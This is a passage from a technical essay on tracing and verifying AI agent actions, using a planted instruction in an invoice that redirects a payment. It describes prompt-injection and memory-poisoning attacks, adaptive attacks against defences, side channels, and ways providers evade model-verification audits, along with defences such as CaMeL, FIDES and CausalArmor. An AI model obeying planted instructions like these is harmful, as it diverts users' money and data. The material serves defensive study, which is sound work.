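In the second case, the verifier relies on the company's word that it asked Ana. That may be enough for a merchant, but it's much weaker evidence in a dispute between Ana and the company, because the company could have signed a mandate she never saw. Anyone who doesn't trust the operator therefore needs to know whose key made the signature, as well as whether the signature is valid.

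The trusted surface serves much the same purpose as Schneier's signing device. AP2 requires the surface to display the mandate's contents. But in the documentation's sample request to a wallet, the agent supplies the confirmation screen's text separately from the mandates to be signed. A wallet that didn't compare them could show Ana one payment and sign another.

If Ana later disputes the payment, an adjudicator can recompute the hashes and match the mandates with the receipts. AP2 doesn't specify how long each party must keep these records or how to retrieve them. It also omits delegation from one shopping agent to another, so it doesn't solve the problem of long delegation chains.

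### Backing and actual use

Google said that more than 60 firms backed the launch of AP2, including American Express, Mastercard and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. The 25 August 2026 version of the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a common format for shopping through agents, lets a business declare that it accepts AP2 mandates.

None of this shows how many real purchases carry a signed instruction. AP2's sample programs use mock payment providers, and its FAQ still places fully delegated purchases "in the near future".

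### Recording what happened to the text

Mandates record what Ana approved and what the agent finally ordered, but not how text changed in between. *Cryptographically Verifiable Intent Chain for AI Agent Content Provenance* (Krishnan, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) proposes a record of those changes. It is an individual Internet-Draft, which has no standing as a standard. The first version was published in March 2026 and expired on 19 September.

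Each agent or filter that handles the text adds an entry containing a hash of what it received and a hash of what it produced, and signs the entry. In an unbroken record,

output hash of entry i = input hash of entry i + 1

The entries go into a separate log. The access token carries only a Merkle root, which a program computes by hashing the entries in pairs, then the results in pairs, until one value remains. An investigator who has kept the token can fetch the entries, recompute the root and detect any later change.

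The sub-agent's operator might deny that the sub-agent passed on the thief's account number, and blame a later filter. If the sub-agent signed a hash of the text containing that number, the denial isn't credible unless someone else had the sub-agent's key. An investigator can also rerun filters that follow fixed rules, such as a check on the maximum amount, to see whether they behaved as recorded.

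The intent chain doesn't record what Ana wanted. Its first entry could include a hash of her request, but the agent, not Ana, would sign that entry. An operator who controls all the signing keys could also write a consistent false record from the start. The equation above also assumes that each step's input is exactly the previous step's output. Ana's agent combined her request with the sub-agent's report, and a single line of entries has no obvious place for a step with two sources.

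The record is mainly for later investigations. Krishnan and colleagues recommend checking the full chain before risky actions such as transfers, but for reading data they ask only that the token contain a root.

### What a signed instruction discloses

Signed instructions create a privacy problem because they show services what a person is trying to do. An ordinary order shows a shop what Ana bought, but an open mandate could also show which other products, shops and prices she would have accepted. That would add to the profiling that Flanagan feared agents' identifiers would allow.

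AP2 addresses this with selective disclosure. For each item d that Ana may want to keep private, her software picks a random value r, called a salt, and puts only the hash H(r, d) into the signed mandate. When a merchant needs to see an item, the agent sends r and d. The merchant recomputes the hash and finds it in the mandate, which shows that the item was there when Ana approved it. The salt stops the merchant from discovering hidden items by hashing guesses and looking for matches. If a mandate allows five shops, the agent can therefore show each shop only its own name, and the trusted surface can add decoy hashes to disguise the number of shops.

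That hides the options Ana didn't use, but whoever checks a limit still has to see it. AP2 lets a shop process its own payments, and such a shop could learn that a customer who paid 80 euros had been willing to pay 100. Two services that receive the same open mandate also receive the same signature and agent key, which they could use to link Ana's purchases.

### Turning a condition into arithmetic

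A zero-knowledge proof could hide the limit as well. It shows that a statement is true without revealing the private data that make it true, so a shop could learn that a price was within Ana's limit without learning the limit.

To prove that an action meets a condition, a program first has to express the condition as arithmetic. Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, gives each condition φ a value v(φ) that is zero if φ holds and positive if it doesn't:

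v(a = b) = (a − b)²
v(φ and ψ) = v(φ) + v(ψ)
v(φ or ψ) = v(φ) × v(ψ)

A range check, such as "x is at most 400", has the value 0 if it holds and 1 if it doesn't. Adding the values of several checks tests whether all of them hold, because a sum of non-negative numbers is zero only when every term is zero. Multiplying the values tests whether at least one check holds, because a product is zero when at least one factor is.

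Let p be the number of the account that receives the money, s the number of S's account and x the amount in euros. Ana's condition becomes

v = (p − s)² + v(x ≤ 400)

A payment of 390 euros to S gives 0 + 0 = 0. Sending the same amount to the thief makes the first term positive, so the condition fails. If S had a second account s′ that Ana also accepted, the first term would become (p − s)² × (p − s′)².

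A compiler then turns the condition into a form that a cryptographic proof system can use. The certificate that accompanies the action proves this statement:

there is some private data w for which R(pub, w) = 0

Here R is the compiled condition for this action, and pub is the data the verifier can see. The agent, or a program that works with it, supplies w and produces the proof. The receiving system checks the proof and rejects the action if the check fails.

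For a longer calculation, w has to include the intermediate steps. One of Gabbay's examples computes 2² = 4 by repeated multiplication. A table that contains only this correct answer fails the check, because it lacks the entry for 2¹ = 2 on which the answer depends.

Ana's bank doesn't need a proof for invoice 17, since it can see the payee and the amount and compare them with her mandate. A proof is more useful when the verifier isn't allowed to see some of the data, or when checking the condition directly would take too long. For example, a company might want to prove to the bank that S is on its list of approved suppliers without showing it the list.

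Gabbay reports no proving or checking times and leaves benchmarks to future work. He also notes that a certificate doesn't rule out a faulty compiler, badly managed proof settings or a poorly chosen policy.

### A prototype for zero-knowledge authorisation

Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, built a prototype and timed it. In their full model, the verifier sees an identifier for the agent, hashes of the request and its context, an identifier for the policy, a one-time number and a time. The proof shows that the agent knows private data for which four conditions hold:

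- The agent's secret key matches its identifier.
- The request matches its hash.
- The context, such as the state of the session, matches its hash.
- The policy allows the request, given the context and the agent's private attributes.

A gateway checks the proof and separately rejects any one-time number that it has seen before or any time outside the permitted window.

The prototype leaves out the context and has one fixed policy. Over 20 runs on a desktop computer, preparing the private data took an average of 62 milliseconds, making a proof took 352 milliseconds and checking it took 309 milliseconds. Each proof was 805 bytes. The times include starting Node.js, the software that ran the programs, so the cryptography itself was faster. That delay would be tolerable for a payment, but might not be for an agent that needs a new proof at every tool call. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández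 expect proving to take longer as policies grow more complex, but checking time to stay about the same.

The test was also very small, with 531 constraints, the elementary equations that make up such a proof. The paper lists a SHA-256 hash of the agent's plan among the conditions, but computing that hash inside a proof usually takes tens of thousands of constraints, so the prototype probably computes it outside the proof. If so, the proof doesn't by itself tie the hash to the plan that was checked against the policy.

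A more general problem is that the agent supplies all the private data, including the attributes that are supposed to show it has permission. None of the four conditions requires a signature from whoever granted those attributes, so an agent that could choose them freely could claim a clearance nobody had given it. A deployed version would need to check the grantor's signature as part of the proof.

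Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández emphasise a different limit most. A valid proof doesn't establish that the system then carries out the approved request, and circumstances may change between the check and the action. This matters most when a gateway approves a plan and another program executes it, and they suggest closing the gap with evidence from the machine that runs the agent. It matters less if the bank checks a proof about one payment and then makes that payment itself. They also acknowledge that nobody has independently audited the circuit and that they haven't tested chains of several agents.

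### A written limit and a wish

Checking that an action obeys "Pay S at most 400 euros" takes two comparisons, one for the payee and one for the amount. "Book the most sensible flight" can't be checked this way, because what is sensible depends on things Ana hasn't listed and may only recognise when she sees the options. She could instead ask for a flight under 300 euros with no more than one stop that arrives before noon. The agent might then book a flight that leaves at five in the morning from an airport two hours away, with 35 minutes to change planes. A proof that this booking meets every limit would be correct, even though Ana might not consider the flight sensible.

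AP2's documentation describes a similar case in which a user asks for two concert tickets as soon as they go on sale, close to the main stage and for no more than 1,000 dollars. An amount limit can express the price, but version 0.2 has no type of limit for "close to the main stage". The agent therefore has to translate that phrase into a list of acceptable tickets, whose product codes may not exist until the sale opens. AP2 has the agent repeat back its interpretation of the request, and lets the merchant require further confirmation if the request is too vague. Both steps help because they involve a person's judgement again.

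Gabbay calls the distance between a formal condition and the real requirement the specification gap, and argues that mathematics and cryptography can't close it alone. That seems right. A proof that a particular model rated the flight as sensible wouldn't close it either, because Ana might disagree with the model. AP2's description of a mandate as "deterministic, non-repudiable proof of intent" is therefore too strong. Its claim about prompt injection is easier to defend, because the limits still cap the damage if planted text leads an agent to choose badly.

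The two instructions differ only in how much they leave out. Ana wouldn't want to pay invoice 17 if the goods had never arrived, and "at most 400 euros to S" doesn't rule that out. But her limit covers most of what she cares about, whereas the limits on the flight omit most of what would make it a sensible choice.

For a task like the flight, it is probably better to let the agent search and have Ana approve the booking. She can then judge the flight herself, including its early start and short connection. But she would still be choosing from what the agent decided to show her. If a planted review had led it to drop the better flights, her signature on the remaining one would be genuine, and the mandate would not show that the review had affected her choice.

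## Tracing which inputs caused an action

Prompt injection, such as the planted line in invoice 17, makes an agent do something its principal didn't ask for, but leaves every signature, token and mandate valid. An investigator therefore has to trace the information that led to the payment to the thief, as well as the authority behind it.

### Instructions and data in one channel

A language model receives its input as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. That sequence contains Ana's request, the operator's standing instructions and the text of the invoice. Software can mark where each part begins, but the marks are also tokens, and the model may still follow an instruction in any part.

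*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which attackers typed database commands into web forms. Engineers solved that problem with parameterised queries, in which a program sets the structure of the query before adding the user's input, so the database can't read the input as a command. This works because SQL's grammar separates commands from values. Natural language has no such grammar, so "Pay this account" could be an order from Ana or a sentence in a file.

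Training a model to ignore planted instructions helps, but it gives no guarantee. Narisetty and colleagues cite a study of twelve published defences, most of which had reported almost no successful attacks. Attackers who knew how each defence worked got past most of them more than 90% of the time. They also cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 on coding tasks, where planted instructions succeeded in 4.7% of cases after one attempt and 63.0% after a hundred. The higher figure matters because attackers can make many attempts. Another group of defences therefore records where each input came from and uses ordinary code outside the model to decide what the agent may do.

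### Labels that follow the data

Most of these defences build on information-flow control, which goes back to a 1976 paper by Dorothy Denning. Every piece of data has a label, and anything computed from the data inherits it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply this to agents. Their simplest version has two labels, T for trusted and U for untrusted. The operation ⊔, called a join, combines them:

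T ⊔ T = T
T ⊔ U = U
U ⊔ U = U

A more detailed label lists everyone who could have written the data, and the join of two labels is the union of their lists. Text derived from Ana's request and an outsider's email would have the label {Ana, outsider}. These labels form a lattice, which here means that any two have a join at least as restrictive as either. A second set of labels can protect secrets by listing who may read the data. The join is then the intersection, because only people who may read both sources should see something derived from both.

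For invoice 17, the two-label version works like this:

1. Ana's request arrives from her own logged-in session, so the software labels it T.
2. The file tool labels the invoice U, because outsiders can write to it.
3. The model reads both and produces a request to pay. The software can't tell which input shaped which word, so it labels the whole request T ⊔ U = U.
4. Before the bank tool runs, a piece of code called a gate checks the label. The policy for payments requires T, so the gate refuses.

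The gate stops the payment to the thief without detecting the planted line. But it would also stop a correct payment to S, because the model would have read the invoice before requesting that payment too.

Tracing also depends on assigning the first label correctly. Narisetty and colleagues consider this step underspecified in every system they surveyed. If Ana copies the text of the invoice into her own message, the software will label all of it T, including the planted line.

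### Keeping the plan away from the data

A more useful design has the model decide what to do before it sees any untrusted text. CaMeL, a 2025 system by Debenedetti and colleagues, turns the user's request into a fixed program. For Ana, the program would read the invoice, extract the account number and make the payment. The planted line can't add a step, such as emailing her bank statement to the thief. It can still change the account number the program extracts, so CaMeL also records each value's source and permitted readers, and checks that record before passing the value to a tool.

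FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, stores untrusted results in variables. The main model sees a variable's name but not its contents. If it needs something from the contents, it can send a question to a second model that has no tools, and the answer goes into another variable. Ana's task might run as follows:

```
read_file("invoice-17")                        -> #file_0    (U)
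query_llm("Find the account number", #file_0)  -> #answer_0  (U)
pay(to = #answer_0, ...)
```

The main model chose to make a payment without reading the invoice, so that choice is trusted, but the account number is not. A policy can check the choice and the account number separately. Costa and colleagues give the example of a message whose recipient must be trusted but whose text need not be. The equivalent rule for payments would require a trusted payee, so the gate would refuse to pay the thief. A policy that checked only the choice of tool would let the payment through. As before, paying S under the stricter rule requires an account number from outside the invoice.

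FIDES can also accept very small amounts of untrusted information. If the second model can answer only yes or no, the label records that limit, and a policy can allow the answer to affect an action. A single yes or no is unlikely to carry a planted instruction, but it can still be wrong about something important. For example, if the question is whether the goods have arrived, a forged delivery note could get Ana to pay for goods that were never delivered.

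Both systems were tested on AgentDojo, a suite of 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments, with attacks planted in the data the agent reads. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack, against 84% for an undefended agent, and no attack within its threat model succeeded. It used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens. CaMeL's developers also demonstrated two side channels, which are indirect ways to leak information. In one, an attacker triggers an error.

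For FIDES, Costa and colleagues used GPT-4o and an attacker who knew the agent's tools. After they corrected cases that AgentDojo had misjudged, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent without label checks. None succeeded once the gate enforced the labels. The checks had a large effect on ordinary work, even with no attack:

| Tasks completed without an attack | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
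|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no label checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic agent, label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Many of the banking tasks failed because they asked the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids. Some other failures happened because GPT-4o confused the variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 16 percentage points more tasks on average than the basic agent with checks, up from 8 points with GPT-4o. Today's models would probably do even better.

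Costa and colleagues labelled as untrusted every field that AgentDojo's attacks use, so every planted instruction arrived with the correct label. The zero therefore shows that the gate works if the labels are right, but not that an operator could label a real mailbox correctly.

AgentDojo also suits systems that plan first. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way. In one of the others, which is almost Ana's task, the agent has to pay a bill stored in a file, and it can predict both steps before it opens anything. *AgentDyn* introduces a harder suite with 60 tasks and 560 attack cases. Every task requires replanning and includes a helpful third-party instruction, such as a login prompt on a checkout page. CaMeL and other systems that depend on an initial plan completed far fewer of these tasks. A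 fixed plan therefore works well for invoice 17 but poorly for finding Ana a sensible flight, where each step depends on the search results.

There is also little evidence about attackers who study the gate and adapt to it. Narisetty and colleagues tested an adaptive attack on Progent, which checks each tool call against a set of rules but doesn't track where the data came from. They used part of AgentDojo and a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. Progent reduced attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written to fool it succeeded in 2.6% of cases. Task completion fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. The low attack success is encouraging, but the test covered only one handwritten adaptive attack, and disguising the malicious step as routine may also have made the agent less likely to carry it out. The work comes from a security company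 that builds its products on this kind of defence, and it has not been peer reviewed.

### Labels that last between sessions

Labels in a running program disappear when the program ends, but an agent's notes and files remain. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) studies agents such as OpenClaw that run continuously under the owner's account, with a memory, a scheduler and access to files. In its main example, an attacker emails a tip about a "daily health-check" that contains a web address the attacker controls, and the agent saves a summary to memory. Days later, without any further action by the attacker, the owner asks the agent to set up the health check from that email, and the agent schedules a job that contacts the attacker's address every day.

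To catch this, the email's label has to survive in the memory note. Maloyan and Namiot give each incoming item b a source tag, τ(b), which records the channel, the sender and the device. Π(b) is the set of sources that contributed to the item. For a new item it is just the source tag, and for anything derived from earlier items b₁ to bₙ it is

Π(f(b₁, …, bₙ)) = ⋃ᵢ (τ(bᵢ) ∪ Π(bᵢ))

This applies Denning's rule again, with set union as the join. The memory note inherits the email's tag. When the agent recalls the note, the tag is added to the current session's set. The text of a tool call is also an item, and it inherits the tags of everything the model has processed in the session, so the model can't remove a tag by rephrasing the note.

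Let Π(α) be the combined set for an action α. The gate allows α only if

Π(α) ⊆ trusted sources, or the owner has approved exactly this action

Each approval contains a hash of the action, can be used only once, and arrives through a separate device that the model can't write to. In the health-check example, the set includes the email's sender, so the gate doesn't schedule the job unless the owner approves it.

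The rule also covers the case Gallo's model leaves open, where the agent starts a new task with the operator's credentials. The session would keep the invoice's tag whichever credential the agent picked.

Tags have to be stored with the things they describe. Maloyan and Namiot propose a companion record beside each skill file (a file of reusable instructions for the agent), and they treat any item without a tag as untrusted. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the deployed form of FIDES instead treats an item with a forgotten tag as trusted. A lost tag interrupts the owner's work under the first rule but could let an attack through under the second. Neither rule helps if a program bypasses the code that assigns tags when it writes to a file, so Maloyan and Namiot also require a sandbox around the agent.

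They showed that a warning inside the model's context is a poor substitute for a gate. In 20 trials, they gave an unnamed model OpenClaw's security warning, the marked memory note and the owner's request. The model scheduled the job with the attacker's address in 19 trials and returned an empty result in the other. In a two-stage version, the attack succeeded in 7 of 10 trials.

There is much less evidence for the gate itself. A test program with five of the ten planned checkpoints blocked the example attack, but it used stand-ins for parts of OpenClaw. Maloyan and Namiot have not yet measured how well the gate works in deployment or how many legitimate tasks it would interrupt. They have preregistered a study of both, which includes 50 harmless tasks. The approval step could also fail in the case they describe. The owner asked for the health check and expects a request to schedule it, so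 she may approve it without noticing the strange address.

### When every output inherits every label

The union rule treats each output of a model as if it could depend on every input. This is a safe assumption, because there is no easy way to rule out an influence, but it makes labels spread quickly. After Ana's agent has opened one outside document, everything it writes in that session is labelled untrusted. Under Maloyan and Namiot's rule, she would have to approve every later step with lasting effects, including those unrelated to the invoice.

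A person or a program has to clear labels, and this is a judgement call. Ana can approve the action, but people who see many such requests stop reading them carefully. The system can accept a yes-or-no answer, as FIDES can, or another model can decide. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes a privacy system that uses a model this way. It first tracks, conservatively, which private records could have influenced an outgoing message, then gives those records to a checker, which returns SAFE or BLOCKED. Tracking helps the checker detect a paraphrase that it would miss if it had only the message, but releasing the message still depends on a model's judgement.

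Labels can also miss an influence. FIDES guarantees that secret data won't pass directly into a place where outsiders can read it, but it doesn't cover what outsiders can infer from the agent's choice of steps. Suppose a planted line asks the agent to pay today if Ana's balance is above 10,000 euros and tomorrow otherwise. The payment date would reveal something about her balance even though no message mentioned it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) argues that such a guarantee is weakest where data and control are interchangeable, as they normally are for an agent that reads text and acts on it. Costa and colleagues explain that blocking these indirect flows too would be too restrictive, because the agent could take almost no publicly visible action after reading something secret.

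One way to slow the spread of labels is to find out which inputs influenced an answer. Costa and colleagues mention work by Siddiqui and colleagues that identifies these messages and generates the answer again from them alone. The new answer needs only their labels, because the model didn't see the other messages when generating it.

### Removing an input to see what changes

Causal attribution tests whether an input affected an action by removing or masking part of the context and checking what the model does without it. A label records only that the input could have affected the action.

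Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, run such a test whenever an agent proposes a risky action, such as sending money. Let C be the full context, Y the proposed action and X one part of the context. The influence of X is

Δ(X) = log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without X)

This measures how much less likely the action becomes when X is missing. Suppose a payment to the thief has probability 0.8 with everything in place, 0.4 without Ana's request and 0.001 without the invoice. With natural logarithms, Ana's request scores log(0.8 / 0.4) ≈ 0.7 and the invoice scores log(0.8 / 0.001) ≈ 6.7. CausalArmor divides both scores by the length of the proposed action in tokens and flags any untrusted input that scores higher than the user's request. An adjustable margin makes the test stricter.

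A second model then rewrites the flagged input to remove instructions and keep the facts. CausalArmor also blanks out the agent's reasoning from that point on, because the agent may already have copied the attacker's instruction into its own notes. The agent then chooses its action again. Without the blanking step, average attack success rose from 0.29% to 1.75%. An investigator who reruns a case faces the same problem, because if they delete the invoice but leave in a note that repeats the account number, the agent may still pay the thief.

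Kim and colleagues tested the system on AgentDojo with three models. The results below are for the suite's standard attack, and the last two columns are for runs without an attack:

| Model | Attack success, before and after | Tasks completed, before and after | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.5% → 0.6% | 53.6% → 56.3% | 1.30 times |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.3% → 0% | 89.4% → 82.5% | 1.27 times |
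| Gemini 3 Pro | 5.1% → 0.1% | 92.8% → 86.6% | 1.22 times |

They also used DoomArena, in which an attacking model rewrites a shop's product catalogue based on the conversation. The attack success rate against Gemini 3 Pro fell from 88.9% to 3.7%, and harmless runs took 1.38 times as long.

These are good results for a defence, but the method has several weaknesses as evidence of what caused a particular payment. Kim and colleagues judged it mainly by whether attacks still succeeded after the rewriting, which doesn't show that it always identified the right input. Companies often don't let outsiders see the probabilities their models assign, so the scores came from a smaller substitute, Gemma 3 12B. Earlier research found that such scores agree closely between models of different sizes, but an investigator would still be measuring how the invoice affected Gemma, not the model that made the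 payment.

Removing one input at a time can also miss a cause. If the account number appears in both the invoice and the sub-agent's report, the agent can still find it when either one is removed, so both could score close to zero. The investigator would have to remove both together to see their effect. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method isn't a full causal model and suggest tests on groups of inputs. They argue that attacks usually depend on one decisive piece of text, which seems plausible for an instruction but less so for a number that appears in several documents.

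Even an honest invoice would probably outscore Ana's request, because the model needs it to find S's account number. CausalArmor would flag the invoice and ask the second model to remove any instructions. But the second model might well leave in a planted line that just gives an account number, because it looks like a fact.

*AttriGuard* (2026) classes a tool call as "observation-driven" if outside data influences it more than the user's task warrants. According to *AgentSentry* (2026), AttriGuard tests this by running the agent again with a version of the outside data that has less control over the agent. Ana's task does warrant taking an account number from the invoice. A rerun could show that the planted line determined the payee, but somebody would still have to decide whether she meant the agent to use that line.

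Researchers with access to a model's internals can also look there for what caused an action. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to tell whether the model was treating text as an instruction or as data. They then edited that activity to see whether the next action changed. The probes could often detect the difference at points where editing it had little effect on the action. On AgentDojo, edits made just before the action or on the planted text reduced attack success, while edits at random positions had little effect. So a probe result showing that the model treated the planted line as an instruction isn't enough to show that the line caused the payment.

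### The payment as a graph

Investigators usually record these connections in a provenance graph. The best-known standard for these graphs is PROV, which the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2013. PROV has three kinds of node: entities (such as files and messages), activities (such as a program run) and agents (whoever is responsible, whether a person or a program). PROV-AGENT, a 2025 extension, adds types for an AI agent's prompts, model calls and tool calls.

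For Ana's payment, the main links would be these:

| Entity | Activity that generated it | What that activity used |
|---|---|---|
| Payment of 390 euros | the bank tool's call to the bank | the payment request |
| Payment request | the agent's model call | Ana's request, the sub-agent's report |
| Sub-agent's report | the sub-agent's model call | the agent's instruction, invoice 17 |
| Agent's instruction | an earlier model call by the agent | Ana's request |

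Separate links show that the bank tool and the sub-agent acted on behalf of Ana's agent, and that the agent acted on behalf of Ana. An investigator who follows the table from the top can trace the payment back to two original sources, Ana's request and the invoice file.

But the graph would be the same if the invoice had contained no planted line and the money had gone to S. A "used" link means only that the model call had the report available. PROV has a separate "was derived from" link, which can't be inferred just because an activity used one thing and generated another. Software that adds a derivation link between every input and every output therefore records possible influence as though it had been demonstrated. The invoice is also a single node, so the graph can't distinguish the planted line from the genuine ones unless the software records them separately.

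An investigator can find stronger evidence for individual links. Account numbers are long, so if the thief's number appears in the planted line, the report and the payment request, and nowhere else in the agent's inputs, it was almost certainly copied along that path. A text search would find this. The flight booking is harder to trace, because a planted review could make the agent drop a good option without any of the review's words appearing in the booking.

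*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) presents NeuroTaint, a system that tries to detect both kinds of influence after a run. It builds a provenance graph, then looks for content that reached a sensitive action and for inputs that affected the agent's decision without being copied. On a new set of 400 scenarios from 20 agent frameworks, 92.1% of the connections it reported were real, and it found 93.5% of all real connections. Its F1 score, which combines these two measures, was 0.928, against 0.522 for FIDES. The comparison favours NeuroTaint because its developers built the test around the kinds of influence it was designed to find, whereas FIDES was designed to block actions as they happen. An error rate of several per cent may be acceptable for deciding which runs to investigate, but it leaves room for doubt in a dispute over one payment.

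For Ana's payment, the strongest addition to the graph would probably be the results of repeated runs with and without the planted line. Those results apply to her payment only if the new runs use the same model, instructions and settings as the original run, and Ana can rely only on the operator's account of what those were.

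## Checking which model produced an output

Even the operator of Ana's agent may not know which model produced her payment request. Some operators buy access through a gateway or reseller, which forwards each prompt to a model hosted elsewhere and returns the text under whatever model name the operator asked for.

### Models that don't match their names

Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, describes an early test in which Gao, Liang and Guestrin checked 31 commercial services that offered Llama models. Outputs from 11 were statistically incompatible with the weights the developer had released.

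Those models are old now, but audits in 2026 found similar problems. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", which resell access to models such as GPT-5 without documenting where they get it. They identified 17 of these services, which researchers had used in 187 academic papers. They tested 24 endpoints (addresses that each offer one model) at three services. Eleven failed a fingerprint check, and three more gave answers unusually far from the official model's. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's service and about 37% through the resellers. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) also found substitutions and inaccurate bills among 10 commercial gateways.

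A mismatch doesn't prove fraud. Zhang and colleagues report evidence of substitution only where the fingerprint matches a specific other model, and they treat even that evidence as probabilistic. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) describes a bug that for weeks kept Anthropic's servers from choosing the most likely tokens. Claude sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English prompts, although nobody had swapped the model.

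### Running the model again

Anyone with a model's weights can try to repeat a run and compare the results. An exact comparison usually fails, because computers round decimal numbers at each step, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). The order of the additions depends on the chip, the software and how many other requests the server is handling. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always choosing the most likely next token, and gave 80 different answers. Special software can remove much of this variation, but only if both sides use the same hardware and programs.

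Their method, Token-DiFR, tolerates small rounding differences and removes a larger source of variation, which is deliberate randomness. For each possible next token i, a model computes a score ℓᵢ, called a logit. The serving software adds random noise gᵢ, multiplied by a setting T called the temperature, and picks the token with the highest total:

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ

The noise comes from a random number generator, and its starting number, the seed, determines every value. If the provider and the verifier use the same seed, they should nearly always pick the same token. The check works like this:

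1. The provider generates an answer with an agreed seed.
2. The verifier feeds the prompt and the answer through its own copy of the model in one pass, which is faster than generating the answer again.
3. At each position, the verifier recreates the noise and finds the token t̂ that it would have picked.
4. It computes z(t̂) − z(t*), where t* is the provider's token. The score is 0 if the two tokens agree.
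5. It averages the scores and compares the average with those from honest runs.

Suppose the verifier's totals for the next token are 9.1 for "4" and 8.8 for "7". If the provider returned "7", the score is 0.3. Rounding might occasionally cause such a mismatch, but a cheaper model would cause it more often.

Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. When the provider was honest, more than 98% of tokens matched. A common way to cheat is quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory and time. Token-DiFR separated honest providers from ones using 4-bit weights almost perfectly within 300 tokens. A milder change, storing only some intermediate results in 8 bits, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. When the honest runs came from a mix of GPU types, the basic method missed a small change in sampling temperature in one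 model.

A simpler test needs no seed and measures only how likely each token was under the claimed model. Karvonen and colleagues could evade that test by adjusting the temperature of the quantized model, but Token-DiFR still detected that model.

Ana's payment request might be only 50 tokens long, which is too short to detect mild quantization. That may not matter to her, because if the named model produces exactly the same request from the recorded inputs and seed, using a quantized copy made no difference to this payment. The check requires the full input, including the operator's standing instructions and the sub-agent's report. The provider also mustn't choose the seed after seeing the input, or it could try many seeds and keep the output it preferred.

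Other methods compare activations, the numbers a model computes internally while producing each token. The earlier TOPLOC method records the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the final layer. Activation-DiFR, also from Karvonen and colleagues, multiplies the list of activations a by a random matrix P that both sides know, producing a much shorter list, f = Pa. The verifier computes its own version, f̂, and measures the distance ‖f − f̂‖. The method detected 4-bit quantization from 2 tokens and needed 25–75% less data than existing methods for similar accuracy.

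Activations give a clearer signal than tokens, but they don't show that the model generated the text. A dishonest provider could write the payment request itself, run it through the right model and return valid fingerprints. If Ana suspects that someone inserted the thief's account number after the model finished, she needs the token check.

### Committing before the audit

A provider can also cheat by behaving well only during audits. In an earlier scheme called SVIP, the verifier asks for a summary of the model's internal activity after the answer has gone out. A provider could answer users with a cheap model and run the advertised one only when somebody asks for the summary. Liu (2026), in *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs*, calls this parallel serving and tries to prevent it by making the provider commit first:

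1. The provider passes the activations at one published layer through a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-describes them as thousands of features, most of which are zero.
2. For each token, it keeps the 32 strongest features and hashes them together with identifiers for the prompt and the answer.
3. It combines the hashes into a Merkle root and sends the root with the answer.
4. The verifier then picks positions at random. The provider has to reveal the features there, along with the hashes that connect them to the root.
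5. The verifier compares the features with a public library of 96 reference patterns and rejects the session if they differ too much.

Liu tested this on models with 1.7, 2 and 9 billion parameters. The check rejected all 17 substitutes, including some trained to imitate the right features, while an SVIP-style check accepted the same substitutes. Liu's check rejected none of 112 honest runs on the smallest model, though with so few runs the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 2.6%. The commitment added at most 2.1% to the running time when the server handled 32 requests together, and 18.5% for a single request.

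The root fixes which features the provider will have to reveal, but it doesn't prove that those features came from the computation that produced the answer. A provider could send the cheap model's answer and then run the real model to make the commitment. In Liu's test this took 97% as long as honest service, so the provider would save almost nothing. That should deter a provider that cheats to cut costs, but it wouldn't deter someone who altered Ana's payment to steal 390 euros, because one extra run of the model costs very little by comparison.

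The reference patterns also come from the library's own test prompts. It isn't clear how well they would suit a long, ordinary task such as reading an invoice.

### Proving the computation

With a cryptographic proof of inference, the verifier doesn't have to assume that cheating is too expensive. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights W and later proves that

y = F(W, x, r)

where F is the model's computation, x the prompt, r the seed and y the answer. The verifier doesn't need the weights or a computer that could run the model. A zero-knowledge proof also keeps the weights hidden.

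Most of F is matrix multiplication, and checking a product takes much less computation than producing it. To check that C = AB, a verifier can choose a list of random numbers v and test whether Cv = A(Bv), which doesn't require multiplying two matrices together. If C is wrong, the two sides almost always differ. Many proof systems for language models use a more elaborate method called sumcheck, which also works when the verifier sees only commitments to the matrices. These systems check other steps, such as rounding, against tables of allowed results.

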